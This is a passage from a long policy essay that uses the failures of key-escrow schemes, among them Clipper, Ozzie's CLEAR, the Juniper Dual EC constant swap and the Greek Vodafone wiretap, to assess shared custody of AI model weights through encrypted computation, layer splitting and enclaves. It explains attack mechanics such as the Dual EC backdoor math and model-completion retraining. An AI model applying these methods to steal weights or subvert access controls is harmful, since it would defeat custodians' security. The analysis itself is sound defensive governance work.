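Ozzie argued that companies already protected equally valuable secrets, the keys they use to sign software updates. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied in *A Few Thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal* (2018) that a vault able to unlock a manufacturer's phones worldwide would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. A company can sign updates a few times a month with very few people present, but police forces in many countries would want the vault opened every day. Green also doubted that the component meant to freeze the phone would withstand attack, since police could already buy tools that defeated Apple's security hardware.

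Eran Tromer, a computer scientist, found a more specific flaw when Ozzie presented the plan at Columbia University. A criminal could rig a phone to display the encrypted PIN of someone else's phone, then let the police seize it. The police would obtain a warrant for the phone they had seized, but the manufacturer would decrypt the other phone's PIN. When an officer typed in that PIN, the rigged phone would transmit it to the criminal. Blaze, Bellovin and three colleagues discussed the plan's weaknesses in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018).

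Tromer's attack closely resembles the one that Frankel and Yung described 23 years earlier. In both, honest custodians release the wrong person's key because they cannot tell which device produced the request. Requiring each phone to prove its identity might have prevented this. Green's objection to the vault is much harder to meet, because the police needed frequent access.

### The altered constant at Juniper

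Micali's and Ozzie's plans never entered general use, so their flaws harmed nobody. But attackers apparently took over an access mechanism in a product that customers of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, relied on. The mechanism involved no custodians or court orders, so it was not key escrow in the ordinary sense, and nobody has proved that its designers intended it to give anyone access.

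Juniper's NetScreen devices connected offices over encrypted links. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, and from 2008 the devices generated them with a method called Dual EC, which NIST had standardized and the NSA had promoted. Dual EC uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. The device multiplies s by Q to produce its output and by P to produce the next s.

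Whoever chooses the points can arrange that P = dQ for some number d that only they know. They can then take an output, sQ, and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives them the next secret number, which lets them predict everything the device generates from then on, including its encryption keys. The method drops 16 bits from each output, so they must first try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a modern computer can do very quickly. Two Microsoft researchers publicly pointed out this danger in 2007.

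Juniper used its own Q instead of the standard one and said it passed the output through a second generator, which should have prevented the attack. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error skipped the second generator. Other changes in the same 2008 release made the attack easier. They could not determine from the code whether any of this was deliberate.

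In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's software and changed the value of Q. Anyone who knew the d matching the new Q could then decrypt traffic from the affected devices just by listening. Anyone who had known the d for Juniper's original Q could no longer use it. Juniper announced in December 2015, more than three years after the change, that it had discovered unauthorized code. The intruder had to change little more than one constant because the rest of the mechanism was already in place.

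The Juniper case is therefore good evidence that an access mechanism can end up serving someone it was not built for. It is weaker evidence about properly run escrow, where a legitimate custodian would eventually notice that its key had stopped working and could report the problem more easily than a secret beneficiary could.

### Avoidable errors and unavoidable limits

Secrecy contributed less to these failures than critics of Clipper might have expected. NIST had disclosed the length of the checksum, and the secret Skipjack cipher had no fatal flaw. But secrecy forced outsiders to infer the rest of the mechanism from experiments, and the government had to rely on the same secrets staying hidden indefinitely inside millions of chips that other people held. Micali and Ozzie disclosed their designs, and critics found flaws in those too, before anyone depended on the systems.

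A more consistent problem was that custodians could do everything correctly and still hold or release the wrong secret, because the safeguard was only loosely tied to what it was supposed to control. Clipper's chips checked that an access field looked right, but not that it would open the call. In Micali's scheme, the judges could verify their shares of the registered key but could not make a criminal use that key. In Ozzie's scheme, the manufacturer could decrypt a PIN without knowing which phone it came from.

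Many of these failures were ordinary design errors. Clipper's engineers could have used a longer checksum and tied each field to its chip, with some added expense and delay. Choosing keys jointly would have removed most of the opportunity for shadow keys. Juniper could have tested whether its second generator was running.

Other failures followed from Clipper's aim of guaranteeing access for someone outside the conversation, which Blaze considered an unusual requirement. The police were not on the line to reject an invalid access field, so the devices had to check it, and those devices belonged to the people under investigation. No checksum could stop two such people from encrypting their conversation with another system first. Blaze noted that the government could have restricted the devices to people it trusted, but only by abandoning its goal of making strong encryption widely available.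 Looking back in 2011, he thought key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism, because of the danger of a large key database and the expense of special hardware.

### Shares and working copies

For model weights, the equivalent problem is that dividing a key ties the custodians' shares to one encrypted file, not to every working copy of the model. A method like Micali's could assure each custodian that they held a genuine share of the key. But it could not show that the encrypted file held the current model, or that the developer had not kept an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

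A genuine Clipper chip would not decrypt a call without an access field, which was meant to tie use of the chip to escrow. Ordinary computers have no such check and will run any readable copy of the weights, or a fine-tuned version, whether or not the custodians agreed to unlock it.

Model custody has one advantage over Clipper, because a frontier model runs in a limited number of large data centers that custodians could in principle inspect, while Clipper had to control devices that belonged to millions of strangers. However, inspection would depend on rules and people, and would have to continue for as long as the model was in use. To enforce custody technically, the computers would have to be designed so that they could not run the weights without the custodians' consent, or so that no single computer ever held the whole model.

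## Whether a model can be used while its weights stay divided

Dividing a key protects a model in storage, but not while it is being used. A model produces text by turning the prompt into numbers and multiplying them by its weights, layer after layer, for every token of the answer. An ordinary computer must be able to read the weights to do this, so whoever controls the computer could copy them.

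Researchers have published several ways around this, but none is a finished solution. Some methods compute on weights that remain encrypted or divided, some give different layers to different parties, and some put the whole model in a sealed area of a chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists "shared model governance" among the unsolved problems in securing AI models.

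### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with a divided number without putting it back together. Suppose one of a model's weights is 5, and two custodians hold the shares 9 and 7, which add up to 5 modulo 11. The model has to multiply this weight by 3. Each custodian multiplies their own share by 3 without learning the weight, which gives 27 and 21, or 5 and 10 modulo 11. Those results add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11, the same as 5 × 3 modulo 11.

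The next layer is harder. It multiplies this result, which is now also in two pieces, by another divided weight. If one number has the pieces a₁ and a₂ and the other has b₁ and b₂, the custodians need

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Each of the two middle terms combines a piece from each custodian, so the custodians must exchange disguised messages to compute them. Steps that involve comparing numbers are harder still. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports that on AI chips, these steps and the rounding of results account for most of the remaining overhead.

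With homomorphic encryption, one computer does the whole calculation on encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. Micali's escrow scheme had a limited form of this property, because multiplying the published test values gave the test value for the sum of the hidden shares. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate a whole language model. Martic, Leike and colleagues explained in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018) that custodians could divide the decryption key among themselves to keep control over how others use the model.

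Martic and colleagues nevertheless ruled out both methods for training large networks. In 2018, each multiplication took more than 1,000 times as much computing as usual under homomorphic encryption, and more than 24 times as much under multi-party computation. Multi-party computation also required the parties to send each other more than 16 bytes per multiplication. Researchers had mostly applied both methods to small tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

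Researchers can now run language models with billions of weights under homomorphic encryption, but very slowly. A common test uses Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, and a prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words. *Cerium* (2025) reports that one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip, took 370 seconds to produce the first token of the answer, compared with 0.03 seconds without encryption. Themis, an open-source system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366 seconds on the same kind of chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) cut the time to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

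An increase from 0.03 to 94.5 seconds is a slowdown of about 3,000 times. That ratio is no better than the one from 2018, although the 2018 figure covers single multiplications and the newer one covers a whole run. The main progress has been in the size of the models. The time on one H100 also fell about fourfold within a year, and if that pace continued, the gap would close in just under six more years.

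These systems protect the customer's prompt, whereas custodians need to protect the weights. Fan and colleagues state that their server holds the weights in readable form and that they do not try to protect them. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes both this usual arrangement and the alternative of encrypting the weights instead. The alternative would probably be slower. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. With encrypted weights, every result after the first layer is encrypted too, so nearly all the later multiplications would involve two encrypted numbers.

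Multi-party computation can hide the weights as well as the prompt, but it is very slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that a three-party system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. BumbleBee, a two-party system running on ordinary processors, took about eight minutes per token, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

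Estimates of the slowdown for small models vary widely. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines the two methods, was roughly 30,000 times slower than ordinary use on models the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) reports that multi-party computation makes BERT more than 60 times slower. These ratios depend heavily on the chips and networks on each side of the comparison, so times in seconds or minutes are a better guide.

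Slow message exchange would be a particular problem for custodians in different countries. Iron, an early system for language models, exchanged about 285 gigabytes of data, and BOLT, a later one, exchanged about 60. The nine founders in the Forethought plan would have to send that much data between continents.

The parties must also behave as the designers expect. Ma and colleagues, for example, assume that their two servers follow the protocol and do not pool what they know. Ma and colleagues also treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise. In other two-party systems, one party holds all the weights and hides them only from the customer, which is not joint custody. If the custodians hold shares of the weights, a large enough group could combine its shares to rebuild the model, as with a divided key.

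All of these measurements used models much smaller than frontier models. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, so a model that fills two terabytes would be 125 times as large. The measurements also cover only the use of a finished model, and training one takes far more computing than answering a prompt.

### Splitting a model by layers

Martic and colleagues proposed a much faster method that gives up cryptographic secrecy. Each party holds some of the model's layers in readable form. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections for Alice's layer. Neither can use the model without the other, and the calculation itself takes hardly any longer than usual.

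The danger is that Bob could replace Alice's layer by training a new one. Martic and colleagues therefore asked how much retraining an attacker would need if they had everything except the missing part, including all the original training data. They defined the hardness of completing a model as

hardness = cost of retraining ÷ cost of the original training

using the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 0 means that the missing part gives no protection. A hardness of 1 means that the attacker gains nothing from the parts they hold, and it can't go higher because the attacker can always start again from scratch. If the original training took 100,000 steps and retraining takes 40,000, the hardness is 0.4.

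They tested five networks. AlexNet and ResNet50 classified photographs. The other three learned by reinforcement, acting in a simulated world and receiving rewards. A3C and Rainbow played Atari games, and IMPALA acted in a three-dimensional environment called DeepMind Lab. In each experiment the researchers trained the network, replaced the weights in one layer or block with random numbers, and measured how long the network took to regain its best performance. The table gives the median result for the better of the two main retraining methods.

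| Network | Missing part | Weights missing | Hardness of full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First layer | 34,944 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet | Second fully connected layer | 16,781,312 | 0.41 |
| ResNet50 | First layer | 9,536 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | First block of the last section | 6,039,552 | 0.36 |
| A3C | First layer | 8,192 | 0.66 |
| A3C | Fully connected layer | 1,179,648 | 0.33 |
| Rainbow | First layer | 8,192 | 0.71 |
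| IMPALA | First layer | 432 | 0.44 |
| IMPALA | Fully connected layer | 3,538,944 | 0.49 |

The size of the missing part made little difference to how hard it was to replace. A3C's first layer was twice as hard to replace as a later layer with 144 times as many weights. Martic and colleagues tested this further with a small AlexNet of 7.5 million weights and a large one of 54.7 million, and found no significant difference in hardness. The type of layer and its position mattered more. In A3C, the early layers were usually harder to replace than the later ones, perhaps because every later layer depends on their output. This pattern was much weaker in Rainbow and AlexNet.

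Networks trained by reinforcement learning were also harder to complete. A damaged game-playing network plays badly, so it no longer generates the experience it needs to learn from. When the attacker had experience saved from the fully trained Rainbow, the hardness for Rainbow's first layer fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Custodians would therefore have to guard the records of a model's training as well as its weights.

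An attacker who would accept a slightly worse model often needs far less retraining. Martic and colleagues also measured how long a network took to regain 80% of the improvement from its original training, compared with the time the original training took to reach that point. By this measure, the hardness was 0.08 or less for every part of ResNet50 they tested, and ranged from 0.08 to 0.22 for AlexNet. This is a serious weakness for custody, because a model that is somewhat worse at designing weapons or breaking into computers may still be dangerous. Today's language models, like ResNet50, have connections that carry information past some of the layers. The researchers thought these connections spread useful features across the network and so made a missing part easier to replace.

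Even the figures for full recovery are only upper bounds, because the researchers tried just a few retraining methods and thought much faster ones probably existed. The networks were also tiny compared with current models. The standard AlexNet had 25.7 million weights, about one three-hundredth as many as Llama 3 8B. However, the researchers gave the attacker all the training data or a full simulator, which one custodian of a frontier model might not have.

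GPT-4's training cost an estimated $78 million, so if the same hardness of 0.4 applied, replacing the missing part would cost about $31 million. That might deter a custodian that is a small company, but would hardly deter a government.

Later work has split modern language models. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) divided the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B between two servers, while the model's owner kept the first and last layers. Three copies of each server did the same work so that the owner could catch false results. The model produced about 40 tokens per second on one machine, but only about one per second when split across the internet. Petals, another system that splits models, has reached six tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights, but it does nothing to stop participants from collecting the parts.

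Shrestha and colleagues argued that nobody could reconstruct the entire model as long as one server stayed honest. The 2018 results suggest a weaker guarantee, because the dishonest participants could train a substitute for the honest server's layers. The owner also starts with a complete copy, because in this design the owner hands out the parts.

### Parts that stop fitting together

In a large shared project, an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names, receiving a different part of the model each time. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, tried to prevent this by continually changing the parts. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants volunteers to train a model together and share the income, a plan that only works if no participant can leave with the whole model.

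For example, suppose one participant's part multiplies by 6 and the next participant's by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The first participant picks a random number, say 2, multiplies their weight by it, and has the second participant divide theirs by it. The parts are now 12 and 2.5, which still give 30. But someone who kept the old 6 and later obtained the new 2.5 would get 15. Real models need large random tables of numbers in place of the 2, and the participants delete each table after using it.

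Ten thousand such changes had almost no effect on how well two small language models predicted text. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the larger one, Llama 3.2 1B, by about 3% and required 10% more memory. Training took 1.6% longer. This overhead is tiny compared with that of encrypted computation.

Long and colleagues also tested what a thief could do with a complete set of parts taken at different times. When they joined mismatched parts of Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation on a single machine, using a model with about one billion weights. Long and colleagues did not test attacks that exploit timing or other information leaking from the computers.

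Joint custody by governments would be harder than the case they studied, which assumed that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. If nine governments ran the model, each would control about a ninth of the computers. Parts taken at the same moment still fit together, so a group of governments that ran every part between them could assemble the model immediately.

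Unlike dividing a finished model, this approach never creates a complete copy that someone could hide or would have to delete, provided the participants hold separate parts from the first day of training. But it also makes the model harder to control. Long and colleagues warned that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would hinder safety tests and could help people run harmful services without fear of a shutdown. They suggested that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior together. Custodians who want to examine a dangerous model closely might need more access than this design allows.

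### One sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a chip that runs code sealed off from the machine's operator. It can produce a certificate showing which code it is running. The chip can read the whole weights inside the enclave, but the operator is not supposed to be able to read them.

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this in an exercise that OpenMined described in November 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) explains how it worked. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on the model. The enclave held both the model and the questions. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not read the weights. Each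 side could approve or refuse every calculation, and the enclave's certificates showed that it had run only code that both had approved. Once set up, the test took less than two hours.

The trial showed that a company and a government body can share control over what a model does without either seeing the other's secrets. However, it used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and questions that were also public, so there were no real secrets to protect and neither side had much reason to cheat. Beers and Toner considered the basic research problems solved but expected the largest frontier models to require significant engineering work.

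The more important limit for custody is that the participants divided only the permission to use the weights, while the enclave held the whole model. As with a divided key, joint control would fail if the developer kept another copy outside the enclave.

Speed is much less of a problem. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites earlier tests in which enclaves slowed the work by less than 7%. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports results for a small language model in which the enclave added about 8% to the running time on an ordinary processor. The model ran 13 times slower on that processor than on an unprotected AI chip, and about 14 times slower with the enclave. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested enclaves with models of up to 70 billion weights, called them the only pragmatic way to protect a language model in use.

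Whether an enclave can resist the government that controls the building is a harder question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of building controls into AI hardware or the services around it. The controls most useful for checking compliance with international treaties, including chips that count their own calculations and chips that refuse unauthorized work, were also the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Counting from the review's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest.

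Ansari proposes that tampering with such hardware should leave evidence, as with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but does not think that tampering must be impossible. This standard is reasonable for a chip that counts calculations, because inspectors who find a broken seal can investigate and the other countries can respond. It is much less useful for weights, because custodians who find a broken seal may learn that someone has copied the model, but they can't get the copy back.

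An enclave also requires everyone to trust the company that makes the chip, since the certificates depend on secrets built into the chip. In the Forethought plan, the custodians' main worry is that the US government might seize the project. If an American company designed the chips, the other founders would need some assurance that the US government could not order the company to help.

### How long the encryption must last

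A thief who copies an encrypted file of weights can keep it for years and wait for a better attack. Such an attack would not weaken Shamir's scheme, but it could expose the weights, because the encryption protects them only while a mathematical problem remains hard to solve.

Homomorphic encryption depends on relatively new mathematics. The security of CKKS, the scheme behind the Llama 3 measurements, relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. CKKS uses lattices with extra structure, which makes calculations faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

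Fan and colleagues assume that this problem is hard, since nobody has proved that it is. A project that encrypted its weights with CKKS would be betting that nobody finds a fast solution while the weights remain dangerous.

The other methods depend on lattices to different degrees. The simplest forms of multi-party computation, like Shamir's scheme, don't rely on a hard mathematical problem as long as the parties do not collude. BumbleBee and several other systems add homomorphic encryption to reduce the amount of data the parties exchange, which brings some of the same risk. The cipher that protects a stored file need not use lattices, but custodians might send their shares to one another under ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on keys that also relies on structured lattices. A spy who recorded those messages might be able to read them after a future breakthrough. Splitting a model by layers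 uses no encryption to hide the parts from the parties who hold them, so its protection depends on the cost of retraining.

Weights may not need to stay secret for long. If freely available models keep catching up within four to eight months, as AISI's estimate suggests, a thief who decrypts a model ten years from now will gain little. Long-term secrecy would matter much more if the custodians' governments stopped everyone else from training comparable models, which is the goal of the Forethought plan.

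### A test at full scale

One public trial could largely settle whether a model can be useful while its weights stay divided. The trial would use a model of frontier size but without dangerous abilities, with its weights divided among independent organizations in several countries from the start of training. Customers would then use the model at normal speed for several months. During that time, some custodians would refuse consent without warning, to check that the model stopped.

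Meanwhile, an outside team would try to obtain a working copy, using the training data and as many custodians' computers as the rules allowed without reaching the threshold. The organizers would publish the extra cost of each answer, and the cost of the cheapest successful recovery as a fraction of the original training cost. They would have to include recoveries that produced a slightly worse model, since those were by far the easiest in the 2018 image networks.

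If answers cost at most a few times the usual amount, and even a partial recovery of the model cost nearly as much as training from scratch, custodians could keep control of a model while people used it. If the team produced a nearly equal model for a few percent of the training cost, dividing the weights would protect them only in storage. The custodians would then have to rely on sealed hardware, and on inspectors to make sure nobody had kept another copy.

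## Whether custodians can be relied on

Even if custodians could run a model without assembling its weights, they would have to guard their shares for years. They might collude instead of checking one another, let an intruder steal their shares, or lose them.

### How Clipper's agents would have released a key

Clipper's escrow agents were NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury. According to EFF's *Clipper Escrow Agents Chosen* (1993), officials told congressional staff in September 1993 that they wanted agencies with experience of handling sensitive information. They ruled out law enforcement and national security agencies because choosing them would have hurt the scheme's credibility, and private companies because they might not last or might let profit dictate their security. The government had not named the agents when it first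 asked for comments on the standard, which was one of the complaints NIST (1994) listed when it adopted the standard.

At the briefing the officials admitted that the arrangement was not really an escrow. An ordinary escrow agent has duties to both sides of a deal, but Clipper's agents would have had duties only to the government. Users could hold them liable only by showing that a failure was willful. The draft release procedures gave no rights to the people under surveillance, and breaking the procedures would not be grounds for excluding evidence from a trial.

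To get a key, investigators would send both escrow agents a certification. It had to name the agency and the person making the request, identify the source of the wiretap's legal authority (for instance, by a court's docket number), state when that authority expired, and give the serial numbers of the suspect's chip and the decryption device. A government attorney then had to confirm the certification in writing. For federal wiretaps, under the draft, the attorney could do this after the escrow agents had released the key.

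Denning and Smid described elaborate precautions inside each agency. Each safe had two combinations, and each agency kept four encrypted copies of its key components, two of them at a backup site. Officers sealed disks in numbered packages that would reveal tampering, and recorded every access in a log that the Justice Department would audit. NIST estimated in its *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

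These precautions would have greatly hindered a burglar or a corrupt clerk, but they were much weaker against an improper request that looked correct. Under the draft, both agents would receive the same certification, and each was to release its component on receipt. The second agent therefore protected users from dishonesty at the first, but added little protection against a dishonest investigator.

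The escrow agents also had limited control over a key after they released it. On the first decryption device, an officer had to delete the key by hand and certify the deletion, with automatic deletion planned for later. The key in a user's own device was permanent, because a user who could change it could have escaped the escrow. Anyone who doubted that the police had deleted their key therefore had to buy a new device. Custodians of a model would be better off, since they can change its key.

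### Two agencies under one president

The main objection, which the National Research Council set out in 1996, was that everyone in the executive branch ultimately answers to the president, so corruption at the top could spread to both escrow agencies. The Council recalled that the White House had tried to use the Internal Revenue Service to harass political enemies. The IRS is part of the Treasury, which would hold half of every Clipper key. The Treasury also had investigators who could conduct wiretaps, so its escrow officers might have received requests from their own colleagues. The release procedures were set by the attorney general rather than by law, so a later attorney general could have changed them.

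Government custodians had some advantages. They could start work quickly, did not need to find customers, and would probably respond faster to the police. The council thought the best argument for them was that voters can replace a government that behaves badly. It also considered several other possible custodians:

| Custodian | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges already approve wiretaps and could enforce the need for an order | They would have to rule on misconduct by their own staff |
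| Private escrow companies | They could compensate customers for an improper release | They might cut corners, and criminals could infiltrate or even found one |
| Makers of encryption products | They could register keys during manufacture | They would face extra costs and might be liable for mistakes |
| The customer's own organization | It would know when someone had taken its keys | The executives in charge of the keys might be the suspects |

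In June 1994 NIST told the Senate that a working group was examining possible escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, and by 1996 the administration seemed willing to accept private ones.

The council was less sure how many agents there should be. With a fixed budget, a few agents could each afford good security, but each would be a "big, fat target". With many agents, a thief would gain less from breaking into any one of them, but each might be less secure. One commercial product of the time let a company divide its master key among up to 255 trustees.

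### What separate custodians may share

If all 255 trustees work for the same company, its management may be able to order enough of them to hand over their shares.

In earlier examples, each of nine custodians had a 10% chance of giving up a share, independently of the others, so the chance that at least six would do so was less than one in 15,000. If there is also a 2% chance of some event that makes all nine fail together, such as a flaw in software they all use, the total risk rises to just over 2%, more than 300 times as high. Adding more custodians hardly helps, because the total can't fall below the 2% risk they share.

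Governments can share weaknesses too. Five of the nine founders in the Forethought plan belong to the Five Eyes. If the US persuaded the other four to act with it, the group would need only one more country to unlock the weights. All nine might also store their shares in the same brand of security device, and an intruder who found a flaw in it could use it against all of them.

The number of custodians is a weaker measure of independence than the smallest number of employers, suppliers or governments that could together deliver enough shares. For Clipper that number was one, the president, even though two agencies held the components. For the Forethought plan it is six if the founders decide separately and buy different equipment, and could be as low as one if they don't.

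### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

Even an honest custodian may not notice an intruder. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on how intruders exploited lawful wiretap software in Vodafone's Greek network. The Swedish company Ericsson included a basic version of this software in its mobile telephone exchanges, but a phone company had to pay millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords that activated it. Ericsson and Vodafone both said that Vodafone had not paid to activate it in Greece.

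From about August 2004 the intruders activated it anyway, using a program they had hidden in Vodafone's exchanges. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) reported that investigators found the program in four exchanges. The targets included the prime minister, the defense and foreign ministers, senior military and police officials, Greece's EU commissioner, activists and journalists. The Greek government disclosed the affair in February 2006 and put the number of tapped phones at about 100.

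Vodafone discovered the program by accident, after asking Ericsson to investigate why some text messages were not arriving. According to The Register (2007), Vodafone then erased the program and the intruders' accounts instead of watching to see who used them. In July 2005 it also erased crucial logs and destroyed the visitor sign-in books at one exchange. Vodafone's chief executive in Greece, Giorgos Koronias, said the company had to react immediately. Regulators fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

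No court has established who planted the program or who listened to the calls. The program was 6,500 lines long and written in a specialist language that few people knew. Ericsson had outsourced much of its exchange software to a company in Athens, so there were people nearby with the skills to write it, but this does not show that any of them did.

The Greek case shows that a large company can overlook an intruder for months, and that four exchanges offer little more protection than one when they run the same software. It doesn't show how well separate custodians would have resisted, because nobody had divided a key. Vodafone's response also shows that custodians who stop a theft quickly can destroy the evidence of who the thief was and how much the thief took.

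Twenty years later, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several American phone companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that they might have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed part of this in a statement on November 13. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied "certain information" that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

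The joint statement did not say that the hackers had used the wiretap systems to listen to calls or enter the networks. Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence than the Greek case that outsiders can take over an access mechanism. But because one campaign penetrated nine companies, it is better evidence that companies can fail to keep intruders out. Records of wiretap requests are also valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which could use them to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. Custodians of model weights would need similar records to hold one another accountable, and would have to guard those as well.

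### Insiders and leaked weights

Abelson and colleagues saw no reason to think that escrow agents would manage their staff better than other organizations with sensitive secrets. AI developers have recently had trouble with their own staff. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, not model weights. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding would appear to be at work while in China.

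In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The alleged bugging at OpenAI and the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's Mythos Preview followed in 2026. None of these cases, including Ding's, is publicly known to have involved stolen weights, but they show that several leading developers have had difficulty controlling people with legitimate access.

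The developers of the two leaked models that RAND pointed to had given outsiders complete copies, so one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to cause a leak. Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

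Multi-party custody would not have helped in either case, because the researchers and the customer wanted to run the models on their own computers. Custody by several governments would face the same problem if each wanted a working copy for its own laboratories.

### The election nobody could count

The clearest recent example of custodians losing a divided key comes from a professional body of cryptographers, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). It elects its officers and directors with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. In 2025 the three members of the election committee each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. *When your security is too secure*, a mailing-list post that reproduced the association's announcement, explains that this rule ensured no two members could collude to determine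 the outcome or read individual votes.

After the voting, one trustee could not help decrypt the result because he had irretrievably lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two trustees had done nothing wrong, but neither they nor anyone else could decrypt the result without his key.

Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identified the trustee who lost the key as Moti Yung. Thirty years earlier, Yung and Yair Frankel had shown that one Clipper chip could send another's access field. Few people knew more about how key custody can fail, so better training would probably not have prevented the loss.

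Heise's *WTF* observed that the association had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The association announced the failure on November 21, 2025 and immediately started a new election. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reported that any two of the three keys would be enough in future, and that Yung had resigned as trustee.

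The voters could vote again, but custodians who lost the key to a model's weights would have to pay to train the model again, which could take hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a frontier model. Letting the developer keep a readable copy would avoid this expense but defeat the purpose of custody.

Spare copies of each share are a better precaution because they reduce the risk of loss without letting fewer custodians act. Clipper needed both of its components, just as the association needed all three keys, but each agent's four copies made a permanent loss unlikely. The government's 1995 draft rules for other escrow agents required at least two copies in separate places.

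### Choosing between collusion and loss

To estimate the effect of the association's change of rule, suppose that each of three trustees has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 2% chance of joining a plot to misuse it, independently of the others.

| Keys needed | Chance that lost keys block everyone | Chance that plotters have enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
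| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

Requiring two of the three keys instead of all three makes a lockout about 50 times less likely and successful collusion about 150 times more likely. This can still be the better choice, because collusion is so unlikely when all three keys are required. The chance of a lockout falls by 5.76 percentage points, while the chance of collusion rises by 0.1176 points. The first change is about 49 times the second, so requiring all three keys is better only if collusion would do more than about 49 times as much harm as a lockout.

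In a society's election, two trustees who read the ballots would do serious but limited damage, which seems unlikely to be more than 49 times as bad as the nuisance of repeating the vote. A ratio that high is much more plausible for model weights. Custodians can retrain a lost model but can't recall a stolen one, and if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, a theft might easily be more than 49 times as bad as a loss. Custodians of a very dangerous model could therefore reasonably choose a higher threshold than the cryptographers did and accept a greater risk of having to retrain it.

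A lockout could also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies rely on the model, so the right threshold may change as people find new uses for it. Custodians who start with a strict rule will probably come under pressure to relax it once many customers depend on them.

A high threshold also gives power to custodians who pretend to have lost their shares. Under the Forethought plan's six-of-nine rule, four governments could block the project by claiming their shares were gone, and the others might not know whether the loss was real. Backups held under joint supervision would make such a claim less believable.

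### The missing failure rate

The percentages in these examples are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The National Research Council warned that procedural risks tend to become real problems in the long run, but said only operating experience could show how serious they were. Clipper provided almost no such experience, because its agents had not released a key in a real case more than a year after the program began.

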